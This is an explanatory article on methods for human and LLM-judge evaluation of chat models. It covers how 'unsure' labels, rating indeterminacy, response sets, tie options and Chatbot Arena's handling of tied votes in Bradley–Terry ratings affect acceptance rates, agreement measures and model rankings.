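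An evaluator can avoid this assumption by keeping unsure as its own category, but that affects measures of agreement. Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, calculated Krippendorff's alpha for the DICES ratings by counting any two different labels as a full disagreement. Two raters who answer safe and unsure then disagree as much as two who answer safe and unsafe. This can overstate disagreement on borderline cases, where the raters may hold almost the same view.

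Another approach is to send each response labelled unsure to a second rater. In the example, that would take 14 more judgements. Suppose the second rater accepts 6 of A's 12 unsure responses, rejects 4 and is also unsure about 2. The rater accepts one of B's two unsure responses and rejects the other. A's range then narrows to 76–78%, B's rate becomes 75%, and A leads under every rule in the table.

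This works only if the second rater has something the first lacked, such as subject knowledge or clearer instructions. Otherwise the unsure label may disappear because the second rater was more willing to guess. The procedure also misses confident mistakes, because nobody rechecks responses that the first rater accepted or rejected. An evaluator can estimate how common these mistakes are by also sending the second rater a random sample of those responses.

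### What studies from 2026 do with unsure

A study from October 2026 shows how an evaluator can report unsure labels without hiding their effect. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, used language models to generate harmful and benign prompts in 60 languages for safety training and testing. They then asked safety experts to check samples in 11 of the languages. The raters judged whether the harmful or benign label on each prompt was correct, so the results are about prompts and not about a model's responses. The instructions told them to choose unsure if they could not determine the label and skip if they preferred not to assess the item. Neuwinger and colleagues kept both in the denominator:

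| Label on the prompt | Correct | Incorrect | Unsure | Skip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful (300 judgements) | 91.0% | 3.7% | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| Benign (300 judgements) | 65.3% | 19.0% | 12.3% | 3.3% |

Excluding unsure and skip would raise the share of correct labels to 96.1% for harmful prompts and 77.5% for benign ones, narrowing the gap from about 26 points to 19. The main finding holds however these labels are treated. Even if every unsure or skipped benign label were correct, the benign share would reach only 81.0%, below the lowest possible share for harmful prompts, 91.0%.

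Separating the two options was worthwhile because they had different causes. Seventeen of the 18 skips came from one person, who skipped the label question on the last 17 prompts in French, so those skips provide almost no information about the prompts. Many of the disputes over benign prompts involved fictional or softened scenarios that some raters still considered harmful. Neuwinger and colleagues think these disputes came partly from faulty prompts and partly from different readings of the instructions.

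In PairPref, Lu and colleagues did the opposite and excluded uncertain items when they calculated agreement on individual replies. Their raters could mark a situation as uncertain, which was separate from deciding that none of the four replies was acceptable. The distinction matters because a rater who rejects all four replies has still made a judgement. At least one rater was uncertain in only 5 of 400 situations. Even if the two raters had disagreed on every reply in those five, the agreement rate would have fallen by little more than a percentage point. Excluding unsure labels is harmless at that level, but it would not have been for the benign prompts in the October study, where raters were unsure about one in eight.

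Neuwinger and colleagues' figures also give some evidence that unsure labels predict disagreement across types of prompt, since benign prompts had both more unsure labels and more raters who thought the label was wrong. But individual raters who disagreed more did not always use unsure more. Four languages had two raters each, and the Ukrainian pair had the lowest raw agreement, 67.5%. They gave different answers on 13 of 40 prompts but used unsure only once, so in at least 12 of those disagreements neither rater had chosen unsure. The Bulgarian pair disagreed on 9 prompts and used unsure 10 times.

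Some of this is probably habit. The one Greek rater was unsure about 10 of 40 prompts, while the two English raters were unsure about one of 80 between them. With so few raters, it is impossible to tell whether the Greek rater was more cautious or the Greek prompts were badly written, and those prompts also had the lowest scores for natural wording. An evaluator who gives each model to different raters could mistake a difference in caution for a difference between the models. Having the same raters judge every model avoids this.

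## When accept and reject are both reasonable: forced choice and response sets

A rater can fully understand a response and still think either label would be fair. Response A to the gym-shoe prompt recommends washing the shoes or using a deodoriser, which is useful to someone who has tried nothing yet but not to someone who has already washed the shoes twice. The prompt does not mention what the person has tried, so a rater could reasonably answer yes or no to "Is this response useful?", and further research would not settle it.

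Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, use the term rating indeterminacy for cases where a rater could reasonably choose either label. An earlier workshop paper, *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* (2024), attributes indeterminacy to instructions that are ambiguous, because they leave out context the rater needs, or vague, because they rely on a poorly defined concept such as "stereotype". Kappa does not measure indeterminacy, because it compares the labels different raters chose and does not record whether a single rater found both labels reasonable.

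The study is about how developers choose LLM judges, but it starts from a model of how people answer that applies just as well when people rate chat models directly.

### How the same views produce different acceptance rates

Most evaluations use forced choice, in which the rater picks the one option that fits best. Evaluations can instead ask for a response set, in which the rater marks every option that could reasonably apply. A yes/no question has three possible response sets: yes only, no only, or both.

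Guerdan and colleagues write the distribution of response sets among raters as θ. For a yes/no question it consists of three shares, θ_yes, θ_no and θ_both, which add up to 1. A matrix F then gives the probability that a rater with each response set picks each option when forced to choose:

| | Yes only | No only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks yes | 1 | 0 | p |
| Picks no | 0 | 1 | 1 − p |

Raters who find only one answer reasonable pick it. Raters who find both reasonable pick yes with probability p. The forced choices that the evaluator observes, O, are the product of the two, O = Fθ, or written out:

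share picking yes = θ_yes + p × θ_both

share picking no = θ_no + (1 − p) × θ_both

(The full model also has a step for careless mistakes, which the main experiments leave out.)

Suppose 30% of raters think only yes is reasonable, 30% think only no is, and 40% think both are.

| | p = 0.8 | p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pick yes under forced choice | 30% + 0.8 × 40% = 62% | 30% + 0.2 × 40% = 38% |
| Include yes in their response set | 70% | 70% |
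| Include no in their response set | 70% | 70% |

The raters hold the same views in both columns, but the majority label changes from yes to no. The columns differ only in how raters answer when both labels seem reasonable to them, and that can depend on things unrelated to the response. Raters who have just read a warning about harmful advice may lean towards reject, and raters who like to be generous may lean towards accept.

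This can also determine which of two models scores higher. Suppose these figures are averages over all of one model's responses, and that for a second model, 50% of raters find only yes reasonable and 50% find only no reasonable. The second model's acceptance rate is 50% whatever p is, so the first model scores 12 points higher if p is 0.8 and 12 points lower if p is 0.2.

### Why more raters do not help, and when "maybe" does

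With enough raters, an evaluator can measure O as precisely as they like, but θ will still be unknown. The three shares in θ add up to 1, so two of them are free to vary, while O provides only one number, the share picking yes. Even an evaluator who somehow knew that p was 0.8 could not tell which of these groups of raters had produced 62% yes:

| Yes only | No only | Both | Share picking yes when p = 0.8 |
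|---|---|---|---|
| 62% | 38% | 0% | 62% |
| 30% | 30% | 40% | 62% |
| 0% | 22.5% | 77.5% | 62% |

Guerdan and colleagues prove that θ can be recovered from forced choices only if every possible response set has its own option. For a yes/no question, adding "maybe" is enough if the evaluator tells raters to choose it whenever they find both yes and no reasonable. Each response set then leads to exactly one answer, and O equals θ. In the example, the evaluator would see 30% yes, 30% no and 40% maybe.

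This depends on raters using "maybe" only for that purpose. A loosely worded "unsure" would also attract raters who lack knowledge or are tired. And if a quarter of the raters who find both answers reasonable picked yes anyway, the result would be 40% yes, 30% no and 30% maybe, which would make the response look better than it is.

An evaluator can instead tell raters which label to choose when in doubt, for example "reject". That sets p to 0, so the acceptance rate is the share of raters who find only acceptance reasonable, which is a strict but clear standard.

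One extra option is not enough for longer scales. A question with k options has 2^k − 1 possible response sets, which is 7 for three options and 31 for a scale from 1 to 5. On these longer scales, raters would have to mark response sets directly.

### What the experiments tested

Developers usually have people make several forced choices for each item, then pick the LLM judge that most often matches the majority label. Guerdan and colleagues tested whether this method finds the best judge, using nine commercial language models and 11 rating tasks from existing datasets. Only two of the tasks were about replies in a conversation, while four were about the quality of news summaries, three about reasoning over short texts, one about toxicity in online comments, and one about whether an article supports a sentence.

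Guerdan and colleagues give more detail in a preprint covering the same 11 tasks and eight judges. Each judge answered every item ten times in each format. For each measure of agreement with people, the researchers picked the top judge and tested it on two jobs. In content filtering, it had to allow or suppress the same outputs as people would. In prevalence estimation, it had to estimate what share of outputs had some property, such as toxicity. An output counted as toxic if the share of raters who included "toxic" in their response sets reached a threshold. The evaluator chooses that threshold, and so decides how to treat borderline cases instead of leaving them to each rater's habits.

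In the final version, judges selected by standard validation with forced choices were up to 31% worse at matching people's decisions about which comments were toxic than judges selected with response sets. In an example in Guerdan's code repository, the best judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, ranked fourth when judges were compared using forced choices.

An example from the preprint's appendix shows how this can happen.

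| | Yes only | No only | Both | Picks yes when forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 50% | 10% | 40% |
| Judge Z | 0% | 60% | 40% | 40% |
| Judge W | 40% | 50% | 10% | 50% |

Judge W has exactly the same response sets as people, but it picks yes when it finds both answers reasonable, and people pick no. Judge Z never finds yes alone reasonable, but its forced choices happen to match people's perfectly. A developer who compared forced choices would choose Z. The measure that Guerdan and colleagues recommend takes the share of response sets that include each option, subtracts the judge's share from people's, and adds up the squared differences. That gives 0.1² + 0.4² = 0.17 for Z and 0 for W. (The preprint gives 0.01 for Z because it leaves Z's "both" answers out of the total for no.)

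The judges in the experiment resolved such cases differently. When a judge called a summary "not fluent" under forced choice, it would also have marked "fluent" as reasonable in an estimated 10% to 53% of cases, depending on the judge.

For the same task, one forced-choice measure ranked GPT-3.5 Turbo first among the judges, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the best estimate of how many summaries were fluent. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo added 28 percentage points of error to that estimate. This result assumes that people's response sets were identical to their forced choices, so the mismatch came from the judges, which the researchers validated with one question and then used with another. A developer who asked the judge for forced choices both times would avoid that particular problem.

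The 31% gap, the largest, also needs some caution. The preprint reports that the researchers picked toxicity comments that had divided the original raters. A random sample would include more clear cases, so the gap would probably be smaller. The original data also combined "no" and "unsure" into one option, whereas the judges could choose only between "not toxic" and two degrees of toxic.

Forced choices also did better when the evaluator kept the proportions of each answer. Measures that compared a judge only with the majority label did poorly even when few raters were assumed to find both answers reasonable. Measures that compared the full distribution of answers, such as 62% yes against 55% yes, were almost as good as response sets until the assumed share of such raters became fairly large. Among these measures, Guerdan and colleagues favour one form of Kullback–Leibler divergence in the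 preprint but recommend a related measure, Jensen–Shannon divergence, in the repository.

### How much of the evidence comes from people

None of the human response sets in these experiments came from people. The people in the datasets had given forced choices, and Guerdan and colleagues worked out what their response sets might have been. They assumed that a fraction β of the raters who picked the negative option would also have marked the positive one:

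share including yes = share picking yes + β × share picking no

If 38% pick yes and β is 0.3, then 38% + 0.3 × 62%, or about 57%, would include yes. The researchers repeated the analysis for a range of β values. They took these values from the language models because only the models had answered in both formats. Further experiments simulated everything, including 50 judges.

Forced choices can hide raters' views however often raters find both answers reasonable, but the size of the problem depends on how often they do. If they seldom do, β is small and a developer loses little by comparing full distributions of forced choices. The study did not measure how often real raters find both answers reasonable.

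The reconstruction also assumes that β is the same for every item in a task, which is implausible. If every rater rejects a response because it is gibberish, the formula with β at 0.3 implies that 30% of them would also have found acceptance reasonable. β should be close to zero for gibberish and much higher for borderline responses.

That matters for a shortcut the researchers propose for evaluators who already have forced choices. They suggest asking for both formats on a small subset, about 100 ratings, and using these to estimate response sets for the rest. In the experiments, judges selected this way were almost as good as those selected with complete response sets. But the shortcut assumes that β is the same on every item, and this was true of the simulated raters, so the test was easy.

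Another assumption is that all raters resolve borderline cases the same way, which Guerdan and colleagues acknowledge may not be true. As with unsure labels, differences in raters' habits can look like differences between models unless the same raters judge both. Even then, the winner can depend on p if one model gives more borderline responses than the other.

### What response sets cost raters

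For a yes/no question, marking both answers might be easier than choosing between them. With many options, marking every reasonable answer is probably harder than choosing one, because the rater has to consider each option separately. Guerdan and colleagues suggest both effects but did not measure them.

In their simulations, when a question had a properly defined option for every response set, one rating per item was as useful for choosing a judge as three ratings per item when it didn't. If that held for real raters, such a question would need two-thirds fewer ratings, which would easily make up for some extra effort on each.

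The repository also describes response sets collected quickly and with some mistakes as good enough for ranking judges. In the simulations behind this claim, raters' mistakes were unrelated to the differences between judges, which may not be true of real mistakes. If hurried raters mark both answers every time, for example, they will make a judge that does the same look better than it is. An evaluator who wants an accurate acceptance rate still needs attention checks.

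Raters may also interpret "reasonable" differently. The prompts for the summary tasks told the judges to mark every option that fits some plausible interpretation of the criteria. A rater given that instruction might be certain that a response is unacceptable and still mark "accept" because someone else could plausibly disagree. Another might mark only the answers they would give themselves. Raters would need examples to use the format consistently, as they would for "maybe".

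### Majority labels and individual raters

An evaluator also loses information by combining several raters' labels into one. To address this, Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, advise scoring a classifier against each rater separately and averaging the scores, instead of scoring it against the majority label.

Suppose 90% of raters accept one response and 60% accept another, so the majority label is accept for both. One LLM judge accepts only the first response, and another accepts only the second. Against the majority labels, each judge is right half the time. Against individual raters, the judge that accepts the first response scores (90% + 40%) / 2 = 65%, and the other scores (10% + 60%) / 2 = 35%. Scoring against individual raters is more sensible, because rejecting a response that nearly everyone accepts is the worse mistake.

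Majority labels can distort a chat model's acceptance rate in the same way. If 60% of raters accept each response, the model's acceptance rate is 100% by majority label but 60% by individual labels.

The advice has an exception when a question has an objective answer and a mistake does the same harm whether or not it was easy to spot. A missed tumour harms the patient just as much if most radiologists would have missed it too. In such cases Resnick and colleagues recommend scoring against the truth, such as a biopsy result. The equivalent for a chat model would be a drug dose, which the evaluator should look up instead of polling raters. When nobody can obtain the truth, Resnick and colleagues prove that no panel size is guaranteed to give the right score. A panel of three can even reverse the order of two classifiers that a single rater would have ranked correctly. They think it is uncommon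 for an objective answer to be unobtainable, because questions without an available answer are usually matters of judgement.

Averaging over individual raters reduces the problem that Guerdan and colleagues describe but does not remove it. In the example with 62% and 38%, a judge that answers yes scores 100% against the majority label when p is 0.8 and 0% when p is 0.2. Scored against individual raters, it gets 62% and 38%. The swing is much smaller, but it still comes from a change in the raters' habits, not their views. Resnick and colleagues treat each label as a valid judgement, but a label from someone who found both answers reasonable is partly arbitrary. An evaluator can deal with both problems by collecting a response set from each rater and averaging over the raters. In this example, yes and no would each match 70% of the raters' response sets, whatever the value of p.

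## How the tie option is worded and how often raters use it

A tie option lets a rater comparing two responses record that either choice seems reasonable. Some evaluators word it to cover only responses of equal quality, while others also include cases where both responses fail or the rater cannot tell which is better.

### Three sets of instructions

In *Aya Model*, Üstün, Aryabumi and colleagues (2024) tested Aya, an open model that covers 101 languages. Paid raters compared its responses with those of other models on 200 prompts per language. Raters who found no winner could choose "both good" if the responses followed the guidelines about equally well, or "both bad" if neither fulfilled the task. They were told to use these labels sparingly, and only if they really couldn't decide. Raters could mark a faulty prompt as "incomprehensible prompt" instead of choosing a tie.

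*PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024) compared 30 models in ten Indian languages and offered raters a single tie option, "both are equal". The paper describes it as a tie between equally good or equally bad responses, but under the guidelines raters were to use it only if necessary, when both responses were garbage or when they could not analyse them. If both responses were good, raters had to pick the better one. A tie should therefore usually mean that both responses were bad or that the rater was undecided.

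In *HREF*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2024) allowed a tie only when two responses were indistinguishable in quality. This is probably the strictest of the three wordings. A rater who likes one gym-shoe response for its brevity and the other for its detail may have no overall preference, but can easily distinguish them. Other parts of the design may also have discouraged ties. In the printed guidelines, Lyu and colleagues ask which response is better without mentioning a tie, and both worked examples have a winner. To qualify, raters had to judge ten pairs that were easy to tell apart. The LLM judge was given a broader definition of a tie, responses that are "similarly good or bad", so its ties don't mean quite the same thing as the raters'.

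| | Tie options | Share of ties | Agreement between raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Üstün and colleagues | Both good, both bad | 15% against two weaker models, 36% against a similar model | 67.4% raw, kappa 0.38 |
| Watts and colleagues | Both are equal | Roughly 20–50% (estimated below) | 70% raw, kappa 0.54 |
| Lyu and colleagues | Tie | 4.9% | 67.0% with the most common answer of three other raters |

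The agreement figures are not directly comparable because Lyu and colleagues compared each rater with the most common answer of the other three, which varies less than one person's answer. Picking a response at random would have matched that answer 48% of the time, and the raters' agreement was a little over a third of the way from 48% to 100%. Agreement was highest for reasoning over numerical data (74.3%) and lowest for open questions (59.5%).

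### The models matter as much as the wording

The Aya results show how much the tie rate depends on the models being compared. Raters called a tie in 15% of comparisons between Aya and two models it usually beat. With the same instructions, ties rose to 36% on average, and to 59% in Hindi, when raters compared Aya with Aya Safe, a version trained to refuse harmful requests. The choice of models may therefore help explain the low tie rate in HREF, along with its strict wording. HREF raters compared a 405-billion-parameter model with 32 others, some of them old and small, so many pairs probably had an obvious winner.

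The agreement figures in PARIKSHA suggest that its raters chose a tie in roughly a fifth to a half of their answers. Raw agreement of 0.70 and a kappa of 0.54 imply chance agreement of about 0.35, close to the 0.33 expected if raters used the three options equally often. If ties had been as rare as in HREF, chance agreement would have been about 0.45. The estimated range allows for rounding and assumes that raters picked the first and second response about equally often, as Watts and colleagues found. The estimate is rough because both agreement figures are averages over ten languages.

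That is a lot of ties for an option that raters were supposed to use only if necessary, but some of the models were very weak. When raters scored responses directly, four of the 14 models tested in Odia got the lowest possible score on every prompt, so a comparison between two of those models could hardly have a winner.

PARIKSHA's published results also include ties that only one of the three raters chose. Watts and colleagues used the majority answer for each comparison, but recorded a tie if one rater preferred the first response, another preferred the second, and the third chose a tie.

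### Direct scores in PARIKSHA

Raters also scored each PARIKSHA response by itself. They gave 0 to 2 points for language, 0 to 2 for how well it did the task, and 0 or 1 for whether it contained made-up content. If a rater ticked the box for gibberish, the response got the lowest score on all three.

Raw agreement on the scores was 0.70, the same as for comparisons, but kappa was 0.49 instead of 0.54. The difference in kappa comes from chance agreement, which works out at about 0.41 for the scores and 0.35 for the comparisons. The kappa that Watts and colleagues used also treats a 1 against a 2 as a complete disagreement, just like a 0 against a 2. These figures give little reason to think that people were more consistent when comparing responses than when scoring them.

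Most raters found comparing responses easier than scoring them. Scoring took longer because they had to search online to check for made-up claims, and some found the idea of a hallucination hard to understand.

### What a single tie option loses

Üstün and colleagues concluded from the Aya Safe comparison that safety training had reduced helpfulness only slightly. Raters preferred the original model in 36% of comparisons and Aya Safe in 28%, and rated the two equally good or equally bad in the remaining 36%. Raters labeled "both good" and "both bad" separately, but the reported result combines them. The conclusion is reassuring if most of the ties were "both good". If most were "both bad", neither model had done the task on up to a third of ordinary prompts, and a developer might not want to release either.

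Some ties involve responses that are not alike. Aya's raters argued that "both bad" was the best label when two responses were wrong in different ways. With only an "equal" option, they would have had to call the responses equal or choose the one with the less serious failure.

In PARIKSHA, raters named a winner in 53% of comparisons where both responses contained made-up content. These choices may have been reasonable, since one false statement was enough for a response to count as hallucinated, and the guidelines told raters to prefer a flawed response to a useless one. But because more than half of these pairs were not marked as ties, an evaluator who wants to know how often both responses contain made-up content needs a separate question about factuality, even if the tie option includes "both bad".

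Some evidence suggests that judges can apply two tie labels consistently, but it comes from an LLM judge working on mathematics problems. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training*, had a language model compare two attempts at the same problem and label the first better, the second better, both equally good or both equally bad. They collected eight judgements per pair and kept the 85% of pairs on which at least five agreed. A human audit gave kappas of 0.67 to 0.77. These are higher than the kappas in the chat studies, but the LLM judge had a reference answer and the voting rule had removed the most doubtful pairs, and ratings of chat responses have neither advantage.

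### Marking each response as appropriate or not

An evaluator can let raters tick every response that is good enough, instead of splitting the tie into two labels. With two responses, this gives four outcomes: only A, only B, both or neither.

Liu, Lange and colleagues, in *Towards Credible Human Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialog Systems Using Interactive Setup*, tested this format in 2023 with four chatbots built on GPT-2, a model far weaker than today's. Crowd workers held a live conversation and saw two candidate replies at each turn. In one version they had to pick the better reply. In another they could tick zero, one or two replies as appropriate, and the conversation continued with a random reply if they ticked none or both. Liu and colleagues compared a baseline chatbot with two others of the same size but different training data, and with a smaller one. Their published figures give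 these outcomes for the ticking version:

| Baseline compared with | Only the baseline | Only the other | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot trained on Topical Chat | 48% | 38% | 10% | 5% |
| Chatbot trained on Wizard of Wikipedia | 43% | 37% | 14% | 6% |
| Smaller chatbot | 49% | 37% | 8% | 6% |

With a single tie option, 20% of the Wikipedia chatbot's turns would have been recorded as ties. The four outcomes show that both replies were appropriate in more than two-thirds of those turns. However, a worker who ticks both replies as appropriate cannot say which is better.

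The share of each chatbot's replies that workers ticked could also measure how often it replies appropriately, but that share depended heavily on how many replies the workers saw at once.

| Share of replies that workers ticked | Shown alone | Two at a time | Four at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 87% | 57–58% | 37% |
| Topical Chat | 84% | 48% | 29% |
| Wizard of Wikipedia | 83% | 51% | 33% |
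| Smaller chatbot | 94% | 45% | 30% |

If workers had applied the same standard throughout, the baseline and the Topical Chat chatbot would both have given an appropriate reply on at least 71% of turns (87 + 84 − 100), but workers ticked both on only 10%. Most workers seem to have treated "tick all that apply" as "tick the best one". The figures for replies shown alone are less reliable, because they come from only 11 to 13 conversations per chatbot and because Liu and colleagues could not screen out workers who ticked every reply. But a lot of careless ticking would be needed to explain a drop from 87% to 37%. An evaluator who wants an acceptance rate should show each response by itself.

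The effort an option requires may also affect how often raters choose it. In another version, workers who ticked neither reply had to write a better one. Liu and colleagues noticed that some workers ticked a poor reply to avoid writing their own. The share of "neither" was lower in this version for two of the three pairs but higher for the smaller chatbot, so the overall effect is unclear.

### Some raters never call a tie

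In Liu and colleagues' data, ties tended to cluster in the conversations of certain workers. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows such habits more clearly, although its raters judged art rather than chat. Fifteen experts compared Chinese paintings on qualities such as composition and brushwork, and could call a tie. Each expert made about 3,000 judgements. Individual tie rates ranged from 0% to 25.7%, and experts who tied more often agreed less with the consensus.

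This could mean that the experts who used ties heavily were less discerning, but some of it may result from how agreement is calculated. If two raters judge the same pairs, and one never ties while the other ties on 25.7% of them, they can agree on at most 74.3%, even if they never pick opposite winners. The consensus of several experts is also seldom an exact tie, so a rater's tie will rarely match it if agreement is counted one comparison at a time.

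Habits like these can affect a model's win rate. The model with 45 wins, 25 losses and 30 ties had a win rate of 45%, 60% or 64%, depending on how the evaluator counted ties. If a rater with the same views never chose the tie option and split those 30 comparisons evenly, the model's win rate would be 60% under every rule.

The Aya study shows how much win rates can change when someone else does the rating. Most of its comparisons had one rater each, but Üstün and colleagues had some rated again. In French, Aya's win rate against mT0x, a baseline that Aya's developers trained for the study, was 72% in the original ratings and 58% in the repeat. In Spanish, against an older model called mT0, it rose from 71% to 83%. The repeats covered only 100 of the 200 prompts, so some of the change is due to the prompts. The published figures do not show how much came from raters using ties differently.

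### What happens without a tie option

Liu and colleagues suggest that forced choice, which doesn't let raters tie, can exaggerate the difference between similar models. When workers had to choose one reply, the baseline beat the Wikipedia chatbot by 62% to 38%, a gap of 24 points. When they could tick freely, they ticked the baseline's replies 57% of the time and the Wikipedia chatbot's 51%, a gap of 6 points. For the other two pairs, the gap was 22 to 24 points with forced choice and 10 to 12 with free ticking.

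Forcing workers to break ties cannot explain all of the wider gap. If they broke ties at random, each chatbot would gain equally and the gap would stay at 6 points. To reach 62% to 38%, they would have had to give the baseline 19 of every 20 turns that other workers had rated as ties. In the version where workers wrote their own replies, 10% of turns were ties, so giving all of them to the baseline would have produced a gap of only 16 points.

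Chance may explain some of the rest, since the forced-choice result comes from 198 turns in only 21 conversations. Workers also answered different questions in the two versions, one about which reply was better and the other about which were appropriate. Liu and colleagues ran the versions at the same time but do not describe assigning workers to them at random. A cleaner experiment would give everyone the same question and randomize who sees a tie option, as Elkjær and Wlezien did with "don't know".

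Forced choice needs fewer turns than free ticking only if it widens the gap between the chatbots. Liu and colleagues also say that detecting a difference of 10 points takes 196 turns with forced choice and 667 with free ticking, but these figures refer to different gaps. The 196 turns are enough to tell a 60–40 split from an even one, which is a gap of 20 points between the chatbots, while the 667 turns are for a gap of 10. By the same formula, detecting a 55–45 split, which is also a gap of 10, would take 784 forced choices.

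A result from GenArena, a system for comparing image generators, seems to favour forced choice more strongly, but it concerns an LLM judge. When the judge could call a tie, it did so too often, and its accuracy was 54.9%. When it had to pick a winner, its accuracy rose to 83.9%. If its other answers stayed the same, it picked the right winner in at least 64% of the comparisons it had called ties, so it could often have identified the image people preferred.

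GenArena measured accuracy only on pairs where people had a preference, so this result does not show that evaluators should withhold ties in general. A tie was always wrong on those pairs, and replacing ties with guesses could only raise accuracy. Suppose the test had included 100 pairs and people had called 30 of them ties. With the same accuracy on the other 70, a judge without a tie option would get about 59 right, and it could get none of the 30 ties. A judge with a tie option would get about 38 of the 70 right, but would score higher overall if it also identified at least 21 of the 30 ties.

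Some LLM judges call ties less often than people do. In the Aya comparisons, GPT-4 called a tie 3% of the time and people did so 15% of the time, even though only the human raters were told to use ties sparingly. In PARIKSHA, when both responses contained hallucinations, the LLM judge picked a winner in 87% of comparisons, while people did so in 53%.

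## How ties enter a ranking: Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena turns its visitors' votes into a ranking of chat models. More than a third of the votes have been ties, so a model's place in the ranking depends partly on how the website counts ties. The website began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, then became a company called LMArena, and took the name Arena in January 2026.

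### How visitors vote

An unpaid visitor types a prompt and reads responses from two models without knowing which models they are. As Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* explained in November 2026, the names appear after the vote, and the website then draws two new models for the next response. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast while the names are hidden count towards the ranking.

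In the 140,000 conversations that LMArena (2025) released, each vote has one of four outcomes: the first model is better, the second is better, a tie, or both bad. Arena's current help page asks visitors to vote for the response they prefer without listing the options, but a guide from Botnation, a chatbot vendor, lists the same four. Visitors have no "unsure" option, but LMArena told them they needn't vote if they were unsure which answer was better, so the ranking leaves out comparisons they skipped for that reason.

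A tie also affects the next vote in the same conversation. In the 2025 design, when a visitor preferred one response, both new models received it as context. After a tie or a "both bad" vote, each new model received the earlier response from its own side, so the visitor was then partly comparing two different conversations. After "both bad", each model also had to continue from a response the visitor had rejected. About 30% of votes came from later rounds of a conversation.

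Since May 2026 the ranking has also included votes from a second format, which has no ties. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* describes an experiment that turns 10% of one-to-one chats into comparisons between two random models. Visitors can skip the vote, and Arena discards the skips. Arena found that these votes favoured the response on the left and models from the same company as the earlier responses in the chat, so it added corrections for both biases when calculating the ratings.

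### From votes to ratings

A plain win rate is a poor way to rank models that have faced different opponents, because beating a weak model half the time is easier than beating a strong one half the time. Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every model a strength and predicts each vote from the two strengths. If A has strength a and B has strength b,

probability that A beats B = a / (a + b)

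The fitted strengths are those that make the observed votes most probable. Arena reports them on the Elo scale, named after the chess rating system, where the gap between two models is

gap in points = 400 × log₁₀(a / b)

A gap of 400 points therefore means that the stronger model is ten times as likely to win as to lose.

The Bradley–Terry model does not include ties as an outcome. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (Kargi and Salinas, 2026) describes Chatbot Arena's convention of splitting a tied vote into two half-votes, one for each model. LMArena has published Arena-Rank, the code behind all its leaderboards, which fits a Bradley–Terry model extended to include features such as response style.

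### Four ways to count the same votes

Suppose A wins 40 votes against B, B wins 25, and 35 are ties.

**Dropping the ties** leaves 65 votes and an estimated strength ratio of 40/25, or 1.60. *An Evaluation Protocol for Generative Conversational Systems* (Lee, Lim and Sedoc, 2020) dropped ties from its pairwise rankings of ten chatbots, but also reported wins as a share of all votes.

**Counting a tie as half a win** gives A 57.5 wins and B 42.5, a ratio of 1.35. In the Bradley–Terry calculation, a vote adds the following to the quantity that the fit maximises, where p is the predicted probability that A wins and y is 1 for a win by A, 0 for a win by B and 0.5 for a tie:

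y × log(p) + (1 − y) × log(1 − p)

For a tie, this is largest when p is one half, so every tie pulls the two strengths closer together. Ties also change what the fitted p means. It now predicts A's share of wins plus half its share of ties, so it is 57.5% here even though A won only 40% of the votes.

**The Rao–Kupper model**, from 1967, assumes that a rater names a winner only if the difference they perceive exceeds a threshold. The threshold enters as a number λ, which is at least 1:

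probability that A wins = a / (a + λb)

probability that B wins = b / (b + λa)

The remaining probability is that of a tie. Setting the first line to 0.40 gives λ = 1.5 × (a/b), and setting the second to 0.25 gives λ × (a/b) = 3, so the strength ratio a/b is √2, or about 1.41, and the threshold λ is about 2.12, or 131 Elo points. A simpler way to get the same ratio is to take the geometric mean of A's odds with every tie counted as a loss (40 to 60) and with every tie counted as a win (75 to 25).

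**The Davidson model**, from 1970, gives ties a parameter of their own, ν:

probability that A wins = a / (a + b + ν√(ab))

probability of a tie = ν√(ab) / (a + b + ν√(ab))

Ties are most likely when the strengths are equal. Dividing A's probability of winning by B's gives a/b for any value of ν, so the ratio is again 40/25 = 1.60. The tie parameter ν is 35 / √(40 × 25), or about 1.11.

| Treatment | Strength ratio | Gap in Elo points |
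|---|---|---|
| Drop ties | 1.60 | 82 |
| Half a win each | 1.35 | 53 |
| Rao–Kupper | 1.41 | 60 |
| Davidson | 1.60 | 82 |

Rao–Kupper and Davidson both reproduce the 40, 25 and 35 exactly, so we can't tell from these votes which better describes how people vote. Their predictions differ more when one model is much stronger. With the parameters above, both predict about 36% ties between equal models, but at a gap of 400 points Rao–Kupper predicts 13% and Davidson 24%.

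The differences between treatments grow with the share of ties. The next table keeps the ratio of decisive votes at 40 to 25 in A's favor and changes only how often visitors call a tie.

| Share of ties | Drop ties, or Davidson | Half a win each | Rao–Kupper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 82 | 82 | 82 |
| 10% | 82 | 73 | 74 |
| 35% | 82 | 53 | 60 |
| 60% | 82 | 32 | 51 |
| 90% | 82 | 8 | 43 |

When a tie counts as half a win for each model, the Elo gap between models A and B approaches zero as ties become more common, even if the voters who pick a winner still favour A by the same margin. The gap therefore depends on how readily the arena's visitors call ties as well as on how the models compare.

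The gap also depends on how many votes come from the format without ties. If the 35 visitors who saw no winner had been in that format and had skipped, the gap would be 82 points instead of 53. If equal numbers of visitors saw each format, it would be 64. Arena's two corrections move the odds towards one side or the other, so they wouldn't remove this effect. As the share of votes from the new format rises, gaps between models could widen even if neither the models nor visitors' opinions of them change.

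With 100 votes, the choice of how to treat ties would matter little, because the gap with ties dropped has a standard error of about 44 points. With 10,000 votes, the standard error would be about 4 points, and the treatments would still disagree by up to 29 points. Arena requires at least 1,000 votes before it lists a model, according to its leaderboard policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*.

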